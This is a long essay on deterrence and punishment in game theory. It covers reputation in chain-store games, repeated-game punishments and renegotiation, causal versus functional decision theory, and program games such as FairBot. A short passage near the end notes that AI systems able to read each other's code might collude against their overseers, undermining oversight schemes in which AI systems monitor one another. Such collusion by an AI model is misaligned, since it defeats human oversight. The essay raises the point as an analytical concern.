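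When these papers appeared, many economists argued that firms rarely start ruinous price wars, because doing so would be irrational. Milgrom and Roberts advise against ruling them out when a firm has several similar markets to protect. They cite early twentieth-century government studies of shipping lines that used "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors, though they admit it is hard to know whether the lines were trying to deter anyone else.

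### When nobody knows which round is the last

The unravelling argument needs a last town to start from. If there could always be another challenger, the chain may have a reason to fight in every round even if everyone knows that it is ordinary.

Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. For example, a chain that does not mind waiting but has a one-in-five chance of closing after each round has a discount factor of 0.8.

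Suppose challengers stay out as long as they have never heard of the chain giving way, and always enter once they have. If somebody enters anyway, fighting her costs the chain *c*. If the chain gives way, there is a chance *m* that other people will find out, and it will then lose *h* in every later round. Those losses are worth *h*δ + *h*δ² + *h*δ³ and so on, which adds up to *h*δ/(1 − δ). A causal reasoner therefore fights if

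*c* ≤ *mh* × δ/(1 − δ).

In other words, the discount factor δ must be at least *c*/(*c* + *mh*). With *c* = 2 and *h* = 5, that is 2/7, or about 0.29, if others always find out, 0.8 if they find out one time in ten, and about 0.98 if they find out one time in a hundred. With these payoffs, Milgrom and Roberts's condition for an endless series in which everyone sees everything also requires δ to be more than 2/7. Kreps and Wilson's model, which has a last town, has the same threshold.

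The inequality rests on the assumption that challengers treat the chain's record as a guide to what it will do next, but Milgrom and Roberts show that they need not. In another Nash equilibrium, every challenger enters regardless of the record and the chain never fights. A causal reasoner would not fight in that equilibrium, because a price war would have no effect on later challengers. There are infinitely many other equilibria, such as one in which the chain gives way in every tenth town and would fight in the rest.

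Even a small chance that the chain will always fight rules out the equilibria that are worst for it, as long as the chain is patient. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proved this for a wide range of games between one lasting player and a series of short-lived opponents. The lasting player's Stackelberg strategy is the one he would most like to commit himself to, and his Stackelberg payoff is what he would get by doing so. The chain's Stackelberg strategy is to always fight, and its Stackelberg payoff is 0. If there is any chance that the lasting player will always use his Stackelberg strategy, no Nash equilibrium gives him less than a minimum that approaches his Stackelberg payoff as δ approaches 1.

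According to *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024), the result holds because, if the long-run player uses this strategy in every round, his opponents can fail to respond as he wants only a limited number of times.

A challenger enters the chain store's market only if she thinks the probability of a price war is at most 0.5. If the chain fights her, the next challenger's estimate of the probability that it is tough will at least double. Starting from 0.01, six price wars will raise this estimate to at least 0.64, and after that nobody will enter. An ordinary chain that always fights will therefore lose at most 6 × 7 = 42. Over a long series, this is very little compared with losing 5 in every round.

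Levine and Fudenberg add that the result needs modifying for games in which the players move in turn, because observers can then be unable to tell different strategies apart. If nobody enters, nobody finds out whether the chain would have fought. This does not hurt the chain, since it wants nobody to enter. But if everyone believes a good restaurant is bad, it may never get a customer who could learn that it is good.

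### Reputations that fade

In the cases so far, anyone who learned of the chain's response knew for certain whether it had fought. In practice, a low price could mean a price war or cheaper supplies, and a firm that appeared to tolerate a rival might be fighting her in ways others could not see.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived player whose opponents see only an imperfect signal of what she does. She is either a committed player, who does the same thing in every round, or an ordinary one, who does whatever suits her best. If the committed player's behaviour is not part of an equilibrium of a single round, the opponents will almost certainly learn eventually which kind they face, so an ordinary player cannot keep up a reputation for commitment forever.

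Both sides move at once in their model, but a chain whose rivals see only its prices can illustrate the reasoning. Once the rivals are nearly certain that the chain always fights, a single concession will hardly change their minds, because they will attribute the unusual prices to chance. An ordinary chain can therefore concede now and then to save the cost of a price war. However, these concessions slowly make its prices differ from those of a chain that always fights, and eventually the rivals notice. The chain can't solve this problem by resolving never to concede. If the rivals expected an ordinary chain to fight every time, they couldn't learn from its prices which kind of chain it was. They would then stop reacting to its prices, and it would have no reason to go on fighting.

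When everyone can see exactly what the chain does, a single concession reveals that it isn't the kind of chain that always fights, so it can have a reason to keep fighting indefinitely. Kreps and Wilson also found that a reputation seems to be more powerful when it is easier to destroy.

This result is consistent with the guarantee for patient players, which also has a version for imperfect signals. The guarantee concerns a player's average payoff, calculated at the start of the series. A very patient player can do well for so long that eventually losing her reputation has little effect on that average. But for any given degree of patience, the reputation will fade if the series goes on long enough.

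Cripps and colleagues think the distant future is often what matters, since an outsider may not know how long a relationship has already lasted. They suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing the opponents' doubts, such as occasional changes in the kind of player they face. If a chain sometimes gets a new owner, its rivals can never be quite sure how it will behave, even if they understood the old owner perfectly.

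### Where a causal reasoner stops fighting

A causal reasoner fights only if enough future challengers will learn of the fight and take it into account. Otherwise, CDT again recommends letting the defection pass, whereas FDT may recommend punishing it.

The last few rounds are the simplest case. An ordinary chain will give way in the last town and may also give way in the five before it. As with a single defection, FDT recommends fighting in these towns only if the challenger can predict this particular chain well enough. A challenger who knows only the chain's record can't predict it that well.

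It also matters whose future is at stake. A manager who retires next month may effectively be in the last town even if his company has hundreds left, unless his pay or pride depends on what happens after he leaves.

Hidden acts create the same difficulty at any point in the series. If nobody else will learn how the chain responded, *m* is 0 and each town is a separate single defection. The chain would then prefer to settle quietly with each challenger, and challengers who expect this will enter. Under CDT, the chain could have good reason to make its future responses public before anyone enters, even though this would make it harder to give way.

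An opponent can also exploit uncertainty about what counts as a defection. Slantchev describes salami tactics, in which an aggressor takes a series of steps, each too small to trigger the threatened response. In his Cold War example, the Soviet Union sends military advisers to East Germany, then sends tanks to Berlin, and then cuts off West Berlin, giving an innocent explanation each time.

If each step does only 0.2 of harm and responding costs 2, the discount factor has to reach 0.91 for a response to be worthwhile, even if everybody sees it. A causal reasoner should still respond if he expects many more such steps in quick succession, because the total harm to come is large. But if he considers each step in isolation, he will never find one worth responding to.

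A particular challenger may also be too expensive to fight. If the discount factor is 0.9, keeping every later challenger out is worth 45 to the chain. It would fight a local shop at a cost of 2, but not a national competitor at a cost of 100. The national competitor can work this out and enter safely. Giving way to her may not even lose the chain the full 45, since local challengers might understand that it did so only because she was so expensive to fight. This further reduces the chain's incentive to fight her.

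A price war could also put the chain out of business. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* points out that the usual guarantees apply to games that are very likely to continue for many rounds whatever the players do. In many settings, however, the opponents' actions affect whether the game continues. A chain that needed six price wars to establish its reputation, but could afford only three, would go bankrupt before it saw any benefit.

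Outsiders can change the chain's incentives too. Li and Pei (2021) find that a small subsidy for entering the market leads a firm that is building a reputation to fight more aggressively, while a large one removes its incentive to fight. With a small subsidy, a challenger stays out only if she thinks a price war is more likely than she would have needed to without it. With a large enough subsidy, she enters even if she is certain of a price war, so fighting can't deter her.

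A reputation helps the chain only if challengers can link its past conduct to the firm they now face. If a chain that had given way could reopen under another name and be treated like any other firm, it would lose little by giving way. Challengers might respond by doubting that any chain with an unfamiliar name will fight, but then a new chain that did intend to fight would first have to prove it.

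Identity is even more complicated for a computer program that bargains on its owner's behalf. Suppose a company runs fifty copies of the program, each facing one challenger per round. If challengers can see every copy's actions in a shared log, one concession could encourage entry against all fifty. Even if only one concession in ten were discovered, fighting would be worthwhile with a discount factor of at least about 0.07, compared with 0.8 for a single copy. If challengers have no log or other way to learn what the other copies did, each copy has only its own record to protect, and a causal reasoner would ignore the other forty-nine. Under FDT, the copies' decisions should be considered together even without a log, provided that challengers can predict how the program decides.

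Updates have the opposite effect if challengers disregard what earlier versions did. Suppose the company's discount factor is 0.95, but after each round there is a one in five chance that a new version will replace the program and make its record irrelevant. The effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. This is slightly too low for fighting to be worthwhile for a causal reasoner that runs as a single copy and whose concessions come to light one time in ten.

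## Two lasting partners who can punish each other

A chain store stays in business while its challengers come and go, so only the chain can punish anyone or build a reputation for toughness. When two firms deal with each other year after year, each can punish the other, including for failing to punish. A firm that follows causal decision theory may therefore have good reason to carry out a costly punishment, even if nobody else is watching and each firm knows what the other wants.

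Suppose A and B are in a partnership with no fixed end. In each round, each partner cooperates, defects or punishes. Punishing means defecting and also giving up 2 to take 6 from the other. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | −2, 6 | −8, 4 |
| A defects | 6, −2 | 0, 0 | −6, −2 |
| A punishes | 4, −8 | −2, −6 | −8, −8 |

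As in the punishment game, someone who defects against a cooperating partner gains 3, and the partner loses 5. The discount factor δ is again the weight of the next round relative to this one.

### What patient partners can sustain

If A and B met only once, both would defect and get 0. The folk theorem shows that many other payoffs are possible if they keep meeting. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other can force on her when she responds as well as she can. Here it is −6 for each player, the payoff A gets by defecting while B punishes her. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin 1986) proves that if two players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can give them any feasible pair of average payoffs above their minimax payoffs.

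The difficulty was giving players a reason to carry out punishments. In earlier proofs, which assumed that players did not discount the future, anyone who failed to punish would be punished himself, and so would anyone who failed to punish him. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, a player loses 2 a round while holding the other player to 0. He will do this only to avoid a longer punishment, in which the next punisher would lose even more and so would have to be threatened with a longer one still. Players who discount the future care little about the later rounds of a long punishment, so eventually making the punishment longer no longer adds enough of a threat.

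In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, both players punish each other for a set number of rounds and then return to normal. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again. Three or more players may be unable to all punish each other at once, so the proof for larger groups gives the punishers a small reward afterwards. Such a reward does not work if everyone's interests coincide, because it would reward the offender too.

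The theorem shows what partners can sustain, but not what they will do. A and B might never cooperate, since defecting is the best reply to someone who always defects. They could even punish each other in eight rounds out of every eleven and cooperate in the other three, for an average payoff of −5 per round. If they were patient enough, each could have causal reasons to continue, because stopping alone would lead to a worse outcome.

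Fudenberg and Maskin also extended the theorem to long games with a known last round. They showed that the right small doubt about the players can bring the result close to any outcome the theorem allows in an endless game. This supports Kreps and Wilson's suspicion that such doubts could produce almost any result.

### One harsh round

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that any course of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce can also be produced by a simple one. Instead of prescribing a different response to every possible history of the partnership, the simple equilibrium has one punishment for each player, which follows any deviation she makes, large or small. The threat of restarting her punishment may be enough to stop her from escaping it. Abreu calls a set of such punishments a penal code.

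*A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) quotes an earlier paper by Abreu on cartels. In that paper, the most severe punishment that treats all firms alike is a stick and a carrot, meaning that the firms suffer one harsh round and then return to the most profitable cooperation that this punishment can sustain.

Suppose A and B adopt such a scheme. After a defection, both punish in the next round, get −8 each, and then go back to cooperating. If either fails to punish, they must repeat the punishment round.

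In the harsh round, B would get −6 by defecting and −8 by punishing, so defecting would gain him 2. But he would then get −8 in the following round instead of 3. Punishing is therefore worthwhile if 11δ ≥ 2, so δ must be at least 2/11, or about 0.18. The same calculation applies to A, who has to take part in her own punishment.

A gains 3 by defecting in the first place and loses 11 in the next round. She will not defect if 11δ ≥ 3, which means δ must be at least 3/11, or about 0.27. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a course chapter on cartels, derives the corresponding conditions for firms that punish each other by flooding the market.

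Partners patient enough to be deterred by the scheme are therefore also patient enough to carry it out. A causal reasoner punishes willingly because punishing brings back cooperation sooner. If A and B could punish each other only by ending cooperation, they would need a discount factor of at least 0.5, even if they threatened to end it forever.

A longer punishment can be harder to carry out. Two harsh rounds in a row would deter defection at discount factors of about 0.22 or higher, if both partners carried them out. But a partner who skipped the first round would gain 2 immediately, and the resulting loss would come only two rounds later, so the partners would carry out the punishment only if the discount factor were at least 0.43.

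The theories can still disagree if punishing hurts the punisher enough. If it lowered his payoff by 5 instead of 2, a harsh round would leave both with −11. The threat would deter at 3/14 (0.21) or above, but punishing would be worthwhile only at 5/14 (0.36) or above. At 0.3, a causal reasoner would skip the harsh round, and his partner would know it. An FDT agent could go through with it if his partner would have foreseen this and cooperated.

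### Talking the punishment away

So far A and B have not spoken to each other. Suppose A has defected and both now expect −8. She proposes that they forget the defection and cooperate straight away. Each would get 3, which is 11 more, and B has no obvious reason to refuse.

If A expects this conversation, she can defect, get 6, and still get 3 in the next round. Defecting no longer lowers her later payoffs, so she defects whenever she can. B can reason the same way, and the partnership is soon worth 0 to both of them. They are both worse off because they can agree on what is best for them after a defection.

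Subgame perfection allows the harsh round because it requires only that neither player gain by backing out alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players who can talk will carry out punishments that hurt them both. If A and B believe that they can cooperate after the harsh round, they have as much reason to believe that they can skip it and cooperate right away. Schelling had made a similar point about a single threat, which both parties want to undo once it has failed.

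Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never prescribes one course of play when both players would prefer another that it prescribes in different circumstances. The harsh round fails this test because both partners would rather go straight to cooperation. Ending cooperation for ever also fails. Never cooperating passes because it prescribes only one course of play, so the partners have no other prescribed course to switch to.

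### Punishments that reward the punisher

Cooperation can survive renegotiation if B benefits from punishing A. Suppose that after A defects, she has to cooperate for one round while B defects. She gets −2 and he gets 6 in that round, and then both cooperate again. B would get 3 less by letting her off, so he has no reason to agree to skip the punishment.

A could refuse this penance and defect, which would raise her payoff that round by 2. But she would then have to do the penance in the next round instead of getting 3, so she accepts it if δ is at least 0.4. The penance lowers her payoff by 5, and she gained 3 by originally defecting, so it deters her only if δ is at least 0.6.

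B can be harsher by punishing her while she cooperates. She then gets −8, as in the mutual harsh round, but he gets 4, which is still more than 3. If he tries to save 2 by merely defecting, he must then do penance himself.

| Response to A's defection | A gets in that round | B gets in that round | Deters from δ = | Both prefer to skip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ever cooperates again | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
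| Both punish for one round | −8 | −8 | 0.27 | Yes |
| A cooperates, B defects | −2 | 6 | 0.60 | No |
| A cooperates, B punishes | −8 | 4 | 0.27 | No |

Although the last response is weakly renegotiation-proof, A and B could both do better. If he merely defected, without the extra harm, she would be better off by 6 and he by 2. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a stronger requirement, under which an equilibrium must never prescribe a course that is worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. When δ is at least 0.6, the milder penance can sustain cooperation by itself, so the harsher one fails this requirement. When δ is below 0.5, no penance without the extra 6 of harm can sustain cooperation, so the partners have no milder alternative.

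In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where the players can only cooperate or defect, cooperation can survive renegotiation at exactly the same discount factors as without it. Farrell and Maskin (1989) agree with the economist Eric van Damme on this in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, a short reply to him. The result is unusual, and it depends on being able to hold an offender to her minimax payoff while her partner does better than he would if both cooperated.

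Many business rivals have no such punishment available. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms that choose how much to produce, a cartel that earns the full monopoly profit can survive renegotiation only if each firm gets more than a ninth of it. If the firms choose prices instead, each needs almost a third. A firm with a smaller share has so little to lose that any punishment harsh enough to make cheating unprofitable would also cut into its partner's large share. In a version of stone, scissors, paper where both players lose if they choose the same thing, the only outcome that survives renegotiation is that of playing the game once.

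Such extreme cases are rare. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that almost every two-player game has a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that wastes nothing if the players are patient. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof of general conditions for such equilibria and corrected it with slightly more demanding conditions.

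### When talking is easy

People do not always behave as this theory predicts. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) had volunteers play a series of two-round pricing games with changing partners. In the first round, two players earned 60 each if both charged a high price, but one who undercut the other could earn 114. In the second round, they could settle on a high, medium or low price, which earned each of them 120, 90 or 30 respectively.

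Undercutting gained a player 54, so a drop from 120 to 90 was too small to deter it, but a drop to 30 was large enough. Players who could chat before the game made such threats. Sending one lowered a player's estimated chance of cheating by 40 per cent, and receiving one lowered it by 26 per cent.

Players who could also chat between the rounds colluded more than anyone else. In theory, they should have agreed on 120 whatever had happened, so nobody should have colluded in the first round. Cheats did talk their way out of some of the punishment, and they lost less money than in any other version with communication. But the players they had cheated reproached them often and with great enthusiasm. Cooper and Kühn think these reproaches, which cost little to make, made up for the smaller financial losses.

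Software agents may have no such substitute. Two bargaining programs could easily exchange proposals between rounds, and a reproach would not deter a program unless it was designed to respond to one. If both programs also looked for agreements that benefited both sides, they would be good at negotiating an end to a mutual punishment, so their designers would do better to rely on penalties that compensate the injured side.

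Partners could also adopt a norm that makes forgiveness risky. Farrell and Maskin describe a proposal by the economist Geir Asheim in which either player can insist at any time on returning to the original norm. If B agreed to skip A's punishment, he could then cheat her and demand a return to the norm. Since neither had carried out the punishment, both would count as having deviated under the norm, and neither would be punished. A therefore has reason to distrust an offer of forgiveness. Safronov and Strulovici (2018) argue in *Contestable Norms* that a lasting norm must withstand both violations and proposals to replace it, and that the norms that do so may be inefficient.

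### Would an FDT agent refuse to renegotiate?

Under CDT, B should sometimes refuse A's proposal to skip the harsh round. He might expect her to defect again if he forgives her once. Suppose they would cooperate in the coming round and never afterwards. By accepting, he would gain 11 now and lose 3 in every later round, so he should refuse if δ is at least 11/14 (about 0.79). If he is less patient, or thinks forgiving her will not change how she behaves later, he should accept.

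Under FDT, B also considers whether A would have defected if his policy had been to refuse. If she can predict him well, refusing probably gives him 3 in every round, whereas accepting gives her a reason to defect and then apologise. So FDT can recommend refusing even if accepting would have no bad effects later. As with a single defection, this depends on how well A can predict B in particular, and on how often A would defect whatever B's policy was. Farrell and Maskin's models contain no such predictors, so this is an inference from the FDT formula, not one of their results.

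B can refuse to forgive without committing to a round that leaves both of them with −8. An FDT agent has no reason to prefer a wasteful punishment if a less damaging one deters equally well. When δ is at least 0.6, B can demand the mild penance, which a causal reasoner in his place would also want to enforce because he gains from it.

The theories are more likely to disagree between about 0.27 and 0.5. In that range, deterrence requires B to give up 2 to do A an extra 6 of harm, and both would prefer to drop this part of the penance. A causal reasoner would agree to drop it if he thought the agreement would not affect later rounds, but an FDT agent would insist on it if A could have foreseen his insistence.

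### Misread signals

Severe threats do no harm between partners who never make mistakes, because those partners never have to punish each other. But real partners sometimes mistake a late payment for a refusal to pay, or fail to deliver when they meant to, and under a strict rule these mistakes can lead to very damaging punishment.

The strictest rule is to stop cooperating for ever after one defection. If A and B both follow it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misreading the other's move in any round, their cooperation will last about 50 rounds on average.

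Tit for tat, the rule of copying the other player's last move, is less drastic but also vulnerable to mistakes. Suppose B wrongly thinks that A has defected. He defects in the next round while she cooperates, then she defects in reply while he cooperates. They keep alternating between 6 and −2, for an average of 2 each instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead both to defect. In the long run, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves and average 1.75 each, however rare the mistakes are.

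They do much better if each ignores an apparent defection 30 per cent of the time. One of them soon breaks the cycle by cooperating, and with the same 1 per cent chance of a misreading they average about 2.95. They can't be much more forgiving. A deliberate defector gains 3 and risks losing 5 in the next round, so defecting becomes worthwhile, even for very patient partners, if more than 40 per cent of defections are overlooked.

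Abreu's scheme recovers faster, but each mistake does more damage. If B alone thinks A has defected, he punishes her while she cooperates, so he gets 4 and she gets −8. Each now believes the other has broken the rules, A because B punished her and B because she didn't punish. Both punish in the next round and then cooperate again. The single misreading lowers his total payoff by 10 and hers by 22.

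A shared record prevents this confusion even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose it shows a defection that did not occur in 2 per cent of rounds and misses 2 per cent of real ones. If A and B go through a harsh round after every recorded defection, false alarms lower each one's payoff by about 0.22 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, they need to punish only about a third of recorded defections to deter real ones, which reduces the loss to about 0.07. They could use a public lottery to decide which recorded defections to punish.

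The scheme requires the partners to punish even when neither believes that the other defected deliberately. If the scheme deters every deliberate defection, both can infer that any defection in the record is a mistake. This is when they have the strongest reason to skip the harsh round, but if they always skipped it, deliberate defection would benefit the defector again.

Talking could help the partners clear up real mistakes, but a defector could also use it to claim falsely that the record was wrong. If B can't tell true excuses from false ones, he has to limit how many he accepts. With a discount factor of 0.9, he can leave about two in three recorded defections unpunished without making defection worthwhile, but with a discount factor of 0.3, he can leave only about one in twenty unpunished.

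## Agents that can read or simulate each other

A chain store that wants challengers to believe it will fight has to build a record of fighting, or hope they already suspect that it enjoys price wars. A computer program could show them its code instead. MacDermott and colleagues observe that people rarely meet exact copies or near-perfect predictors of themselves, whereas other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or its weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. FDT's argument for punishing requires that the defector forecast the punisher's decision. Inspection makes good forecasts much easier, but it also gives causal reasoners new reasons to punish.

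### Programs that read programs

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz studied such games in 2004, and Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, explains them with a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. One of Tennenholtz's programs cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. Against this program, a player gets 2 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting any other. Two copies of it therefore form a program equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

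The same approach works for the punishment game. Suppose A's program decides whether to defect and B's decides whether to punish. B could submit this:

```
Deterrer(other):
    if other(Deterrer) = defect, punish
    otherwise, leave other alone
```

Deterrer works out what the other program would do when paired with it, and punishes if the answer is "defect". A could test B's program by pairing it with AlwaysDefect, a program that defects against everyone:

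```
Tester(other):
    if other(AlwaysDefect) = punish, cooperate
    otherwise, defect
```

When Tester meets Deterrer, Tester finds that Deterrer would punish AlwaysDefect, so Tester cooperates. Deterrer then doesn't punish it, and both players get 0. Programs that simulate each other can loop forever, but these simulations end when they reach AlwaysDefect, which doesn't simulate anything.

B has a good causal reason to submit Deterrer, because A's program will read whatever he submits and respond to it. Against Tester, he gets 0 with Deterrer and −5 with a program that never punishes. A can't do better either, since any program that defects against Deterrer gets her −3. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium, and neither designer needs FDT to choose them. If A submitted AlwaysDefect anyway, Deterrer would punish it and B would end with −7. As with an automatic missile system, nobody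 would have to decide to retaliate at that point.

However, B can't be sure that A's program will respond to his. AlwaysDefect and a program that never punishes also form an equilibrium, so each designer would like to publish an unresponsive program first, as in any commitment race. Never punishing gets B −5 against both Tester and AlwaysDefect. Deterrer gets him 0 against Tester and −7 against AlwaysDefect, so he should submit Deterrer if he thinks the chance of meeting a program like Tester is more than 2/7.

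B should not submit a program that applies CDT after seeing the defection. Such a program would not punish, because by then punishing could only lose it 2, and Tester would detect this and defect. A causal reasoner choosing which program to submit therefore has reason to reject one that will use CDT.

### Cooperation by proof

Tennenholtz's program is fragile. Critch points out that it would defect against a version of itself with one extra comment, and that a C++ version would defect against a Python version. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 from this mistake. If B's program punished everything except copies of itself, it could give up 2 to inflict a loss of 6 on a harmless program with a stray comment. Deterrer avoids this by checking what the other program does, but it would get stuck in a loop if A's program tried to simulate its own meeting with Deterrer.

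Critch's solution is a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain number of characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, every one of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

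Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, from mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If it has a short enough proof, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can establish this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

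Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, and earlier programs of this kind were too idealised for any computer to run. Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. He also showed that any two programs, even different ones, will cooperate if each cooperates on finding a proof that the other will, provided that each program's limit on proof length is high enough and increases with the length of the other's code. If the proof system is efficient, the limit has to grow only slightly faster than the length of the code.

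The result is not yet a practical method. Critch shows that a high enough limit exists but doesn't calculate one, and he limits the length of the proofs, not the time spent looking for them. If a program tried every possible text, the time needed would grow exponentially with the limit.

Critch's programs can only cooperate or defect. A version that could punish would need a rule for programs it can't analyse. If it punished every program that it couldn't prove would cooperate, it would punish harmless programs with complicated code. If it punished only programs that it could prove would defect, designers would have a reason to make their code impossible to analyse. B can avoid this problem by waiting to see what A does. Then only A needs a proof. It has to prove that B would punish a defection, and B has every reason to make that proof easy to find.

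Cooperation between programs can harm others. MacDermott and colleagues note that some proposals for keeping AI systems honest have the systems police one another and rely on them not cooperating. Systems that could read each other's code might collude against their overseers.

Critch concludes that CDT is not an adequate framework for programs that reason about each other's code. He imagines two FairBots in separate rooms that print their answers at the same moment. What one prints can't affect what the other prints, so by causal reasoning each would do better to print "defect" and get a payoff of 3. But no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will too. Critch therefore thinks it is a mistake to criticise FairBot for missing an outcome no program could reach.

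A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still submit FairBot. As Critch says, each FairBot benefits because its opponent has read its code, which happens before the FairBot computes its own answer. So the designer's choice of code causes the cooperation. Critch's argument is a problem for CDT only if someone still has to choose between cooperating and defecting after the other side has read the code. FairBot makes no such choice, because it follows its rule without comparing payoffs.

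### Changing before an inspection

An agent that can edit its own code can choose its own dispositions, as a designer would. Suppose B follows CDT and learns in June that people will start inspecting him in July. If he rewrites himself as a punisher now, the people who inspect him will expect punishment. If their forecasts are right 90 per cent of the time, the change raises his expected payoff by 3.8 per encounter, so he should make it unless the rewriting itself would lose him more than he gains.

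The change does not affect predictions made before it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a predictor who relies on a person's DNA at birth. No later commitment by that person can affect the prediction.

Suppose A copied B's code in March, studied it, and irrevocably decided to defect. When B rewrites his code in June, CDT gives him no reason to make the new version punish A, because the rewrite cannot change her decision. The same is true of any forecast made before a commitment. Under CDT, B should therefore exempt A and anyone else whom the new code could not have influenced.

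This exemption shouldn't cover everyone who relied on an old copy. If it did, people would use the March copy instead of inspecting the new code, and could then defect safely. Someone who chose the old copy for this reason in July would be responding to the June change, so B should have written the new code to punish her. If he can't tell the two kinds of defector apart, punishing them all is better than sparing them all when the new code can deter more than 2/7 of the people he meets.

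Inspection also helps only if people believe the code they read is the code that will run. A company could publish the code of a punisher and secretly run a more lenient program, much as a prime minister could sound resolute but write "do not retaliate" in the sealed letter. With the usual payoffs, though, A will cooperate if she thinks the published code is more likely than not to be genuine.

### An agent that might be the simulation

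A could also find out what B would do by running a copy of him. Suppose A shows the copy a defection and defects for real only if the copy doesn't retaliate. The copy has B's memories and sees what B would see, so an agent who sees a defection can't be sure whether he is the real B or the copy. If he is the copy, his response will affect whether A defects for real, and CDT can take that into account.

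Cooper and colleagues examine how this idea applies to causal reasoners. If such an agent faces Newcomb's problem and thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, she should take only the closed box. If she is simulated, this choice earns the real agent a million dollars, and if she is real, it costs her a thousand, for an average gain of 499,500 dollars. This assumes that a simulated agent cares about what the real one gets.

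The same reasoning applies to punishment, which Cooper and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose B cares only about the real outcome and assumes that his real self would not punish a defection. If he is the copy, punishing makes A cooperate, so the real B gets 0 instead of −5. If he is real, punishing lowers his payoff by 2. With a probability *p* of being the copy, he should punish if 5*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/7. If he expects his real self to punish, preventing the defection avoids a loss of 7 instead of 5, and the threshold falls to 2/9.

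There is disagreement about how likely B should think it is that he is the copy. On one view, which Cooper and colleagues call Generalised Thirding, the probability that an agent is in a particular situation is proportional to the number of copies of itself it expects to be there. If A always runs one simulation and B expects to let defections pass, then one simulated B and one real B will see a defection. B should therefore give a probability of one half to being simulated, which is enough to make him punish. If he expects to punish, the real B will never see a defection, so if he sees one he can be sure that he is the copy.

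Cooper and colleagues model a less accurate predictor, A, as running a simulation only some of the time and otherwise tossing a coin. She has to run a simulation 80 per cent of the time to be right 90 per cent of the time. The table shows what Generalised Thirding then implies for B.

| A's accuracy | Chance that B is the copy if he expects to let it pass | Chance that B is the copy if he expects to punish | CDT allows B to |
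|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 15% | 18% | Let it pass |
| 0.6 | 25% | 33% | Do either |
| 0.75 | 40% | 67% | Punish |
| 0.9 | 47% | 89% | Punish |

Here, CDT allows a policy if B has no causal reason to depart from it when he expects to follow it. At an accuracy of 0.6, CDT allows both always punishing and never punishing. Punishing is slightly better on average, but a B who expects to be lenient has no causal reason to switch.

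Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, CDT allows the policy the agent would have chosen in advance, but it may also allow much worse ones. In one of their examples, an agent plays a kind of prisoner's dilemma against a twin who reasons much as she does. CDT allows her to never cooperate, to cooperate about 36 per cent of the time, which is the worst possible policy, or to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, which is the best.

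The proofs depend on how the prediction varies with the agent's policy. In the simplest case, the predictor samples the agent's choice a fixed number of times and follows a rule, such as going with the majority of three simulations. More generally, the prediction must vary continuously with the policy, so that a tiny change in how often the agent does something never makes the prediction jump. Simulations can then approximate this relationship arbitrarily closely. If the relationship is also differentiable, the agent can use a single set of beliefs about who she might be, even if the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. The predictor's random choices must also be independent of each other.

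Reading code can break the continuity condition. If A could read B's exact chance of punishing, she would defect whenever it was below one half and cooperate whenever it was above. Her response would jump at one half, so the proofs would no longer apply. Cooper and colleagues show that for some problems with such jumps, no reasonable beliefs about being simulated would lead a causal reasoner to the best policy. Beliefs are "reasonable", roughly, if the agent takes seriously the possibility that she is any one of the exact copies of her that might exist, but does not believe she is in a situation that could never arise.

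### Would such agents be selected?

If being readable makes FDT agents better off, one might expect them to become more common. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) tests this with computer simulations in which agents that earn more are more likely to reproduce.

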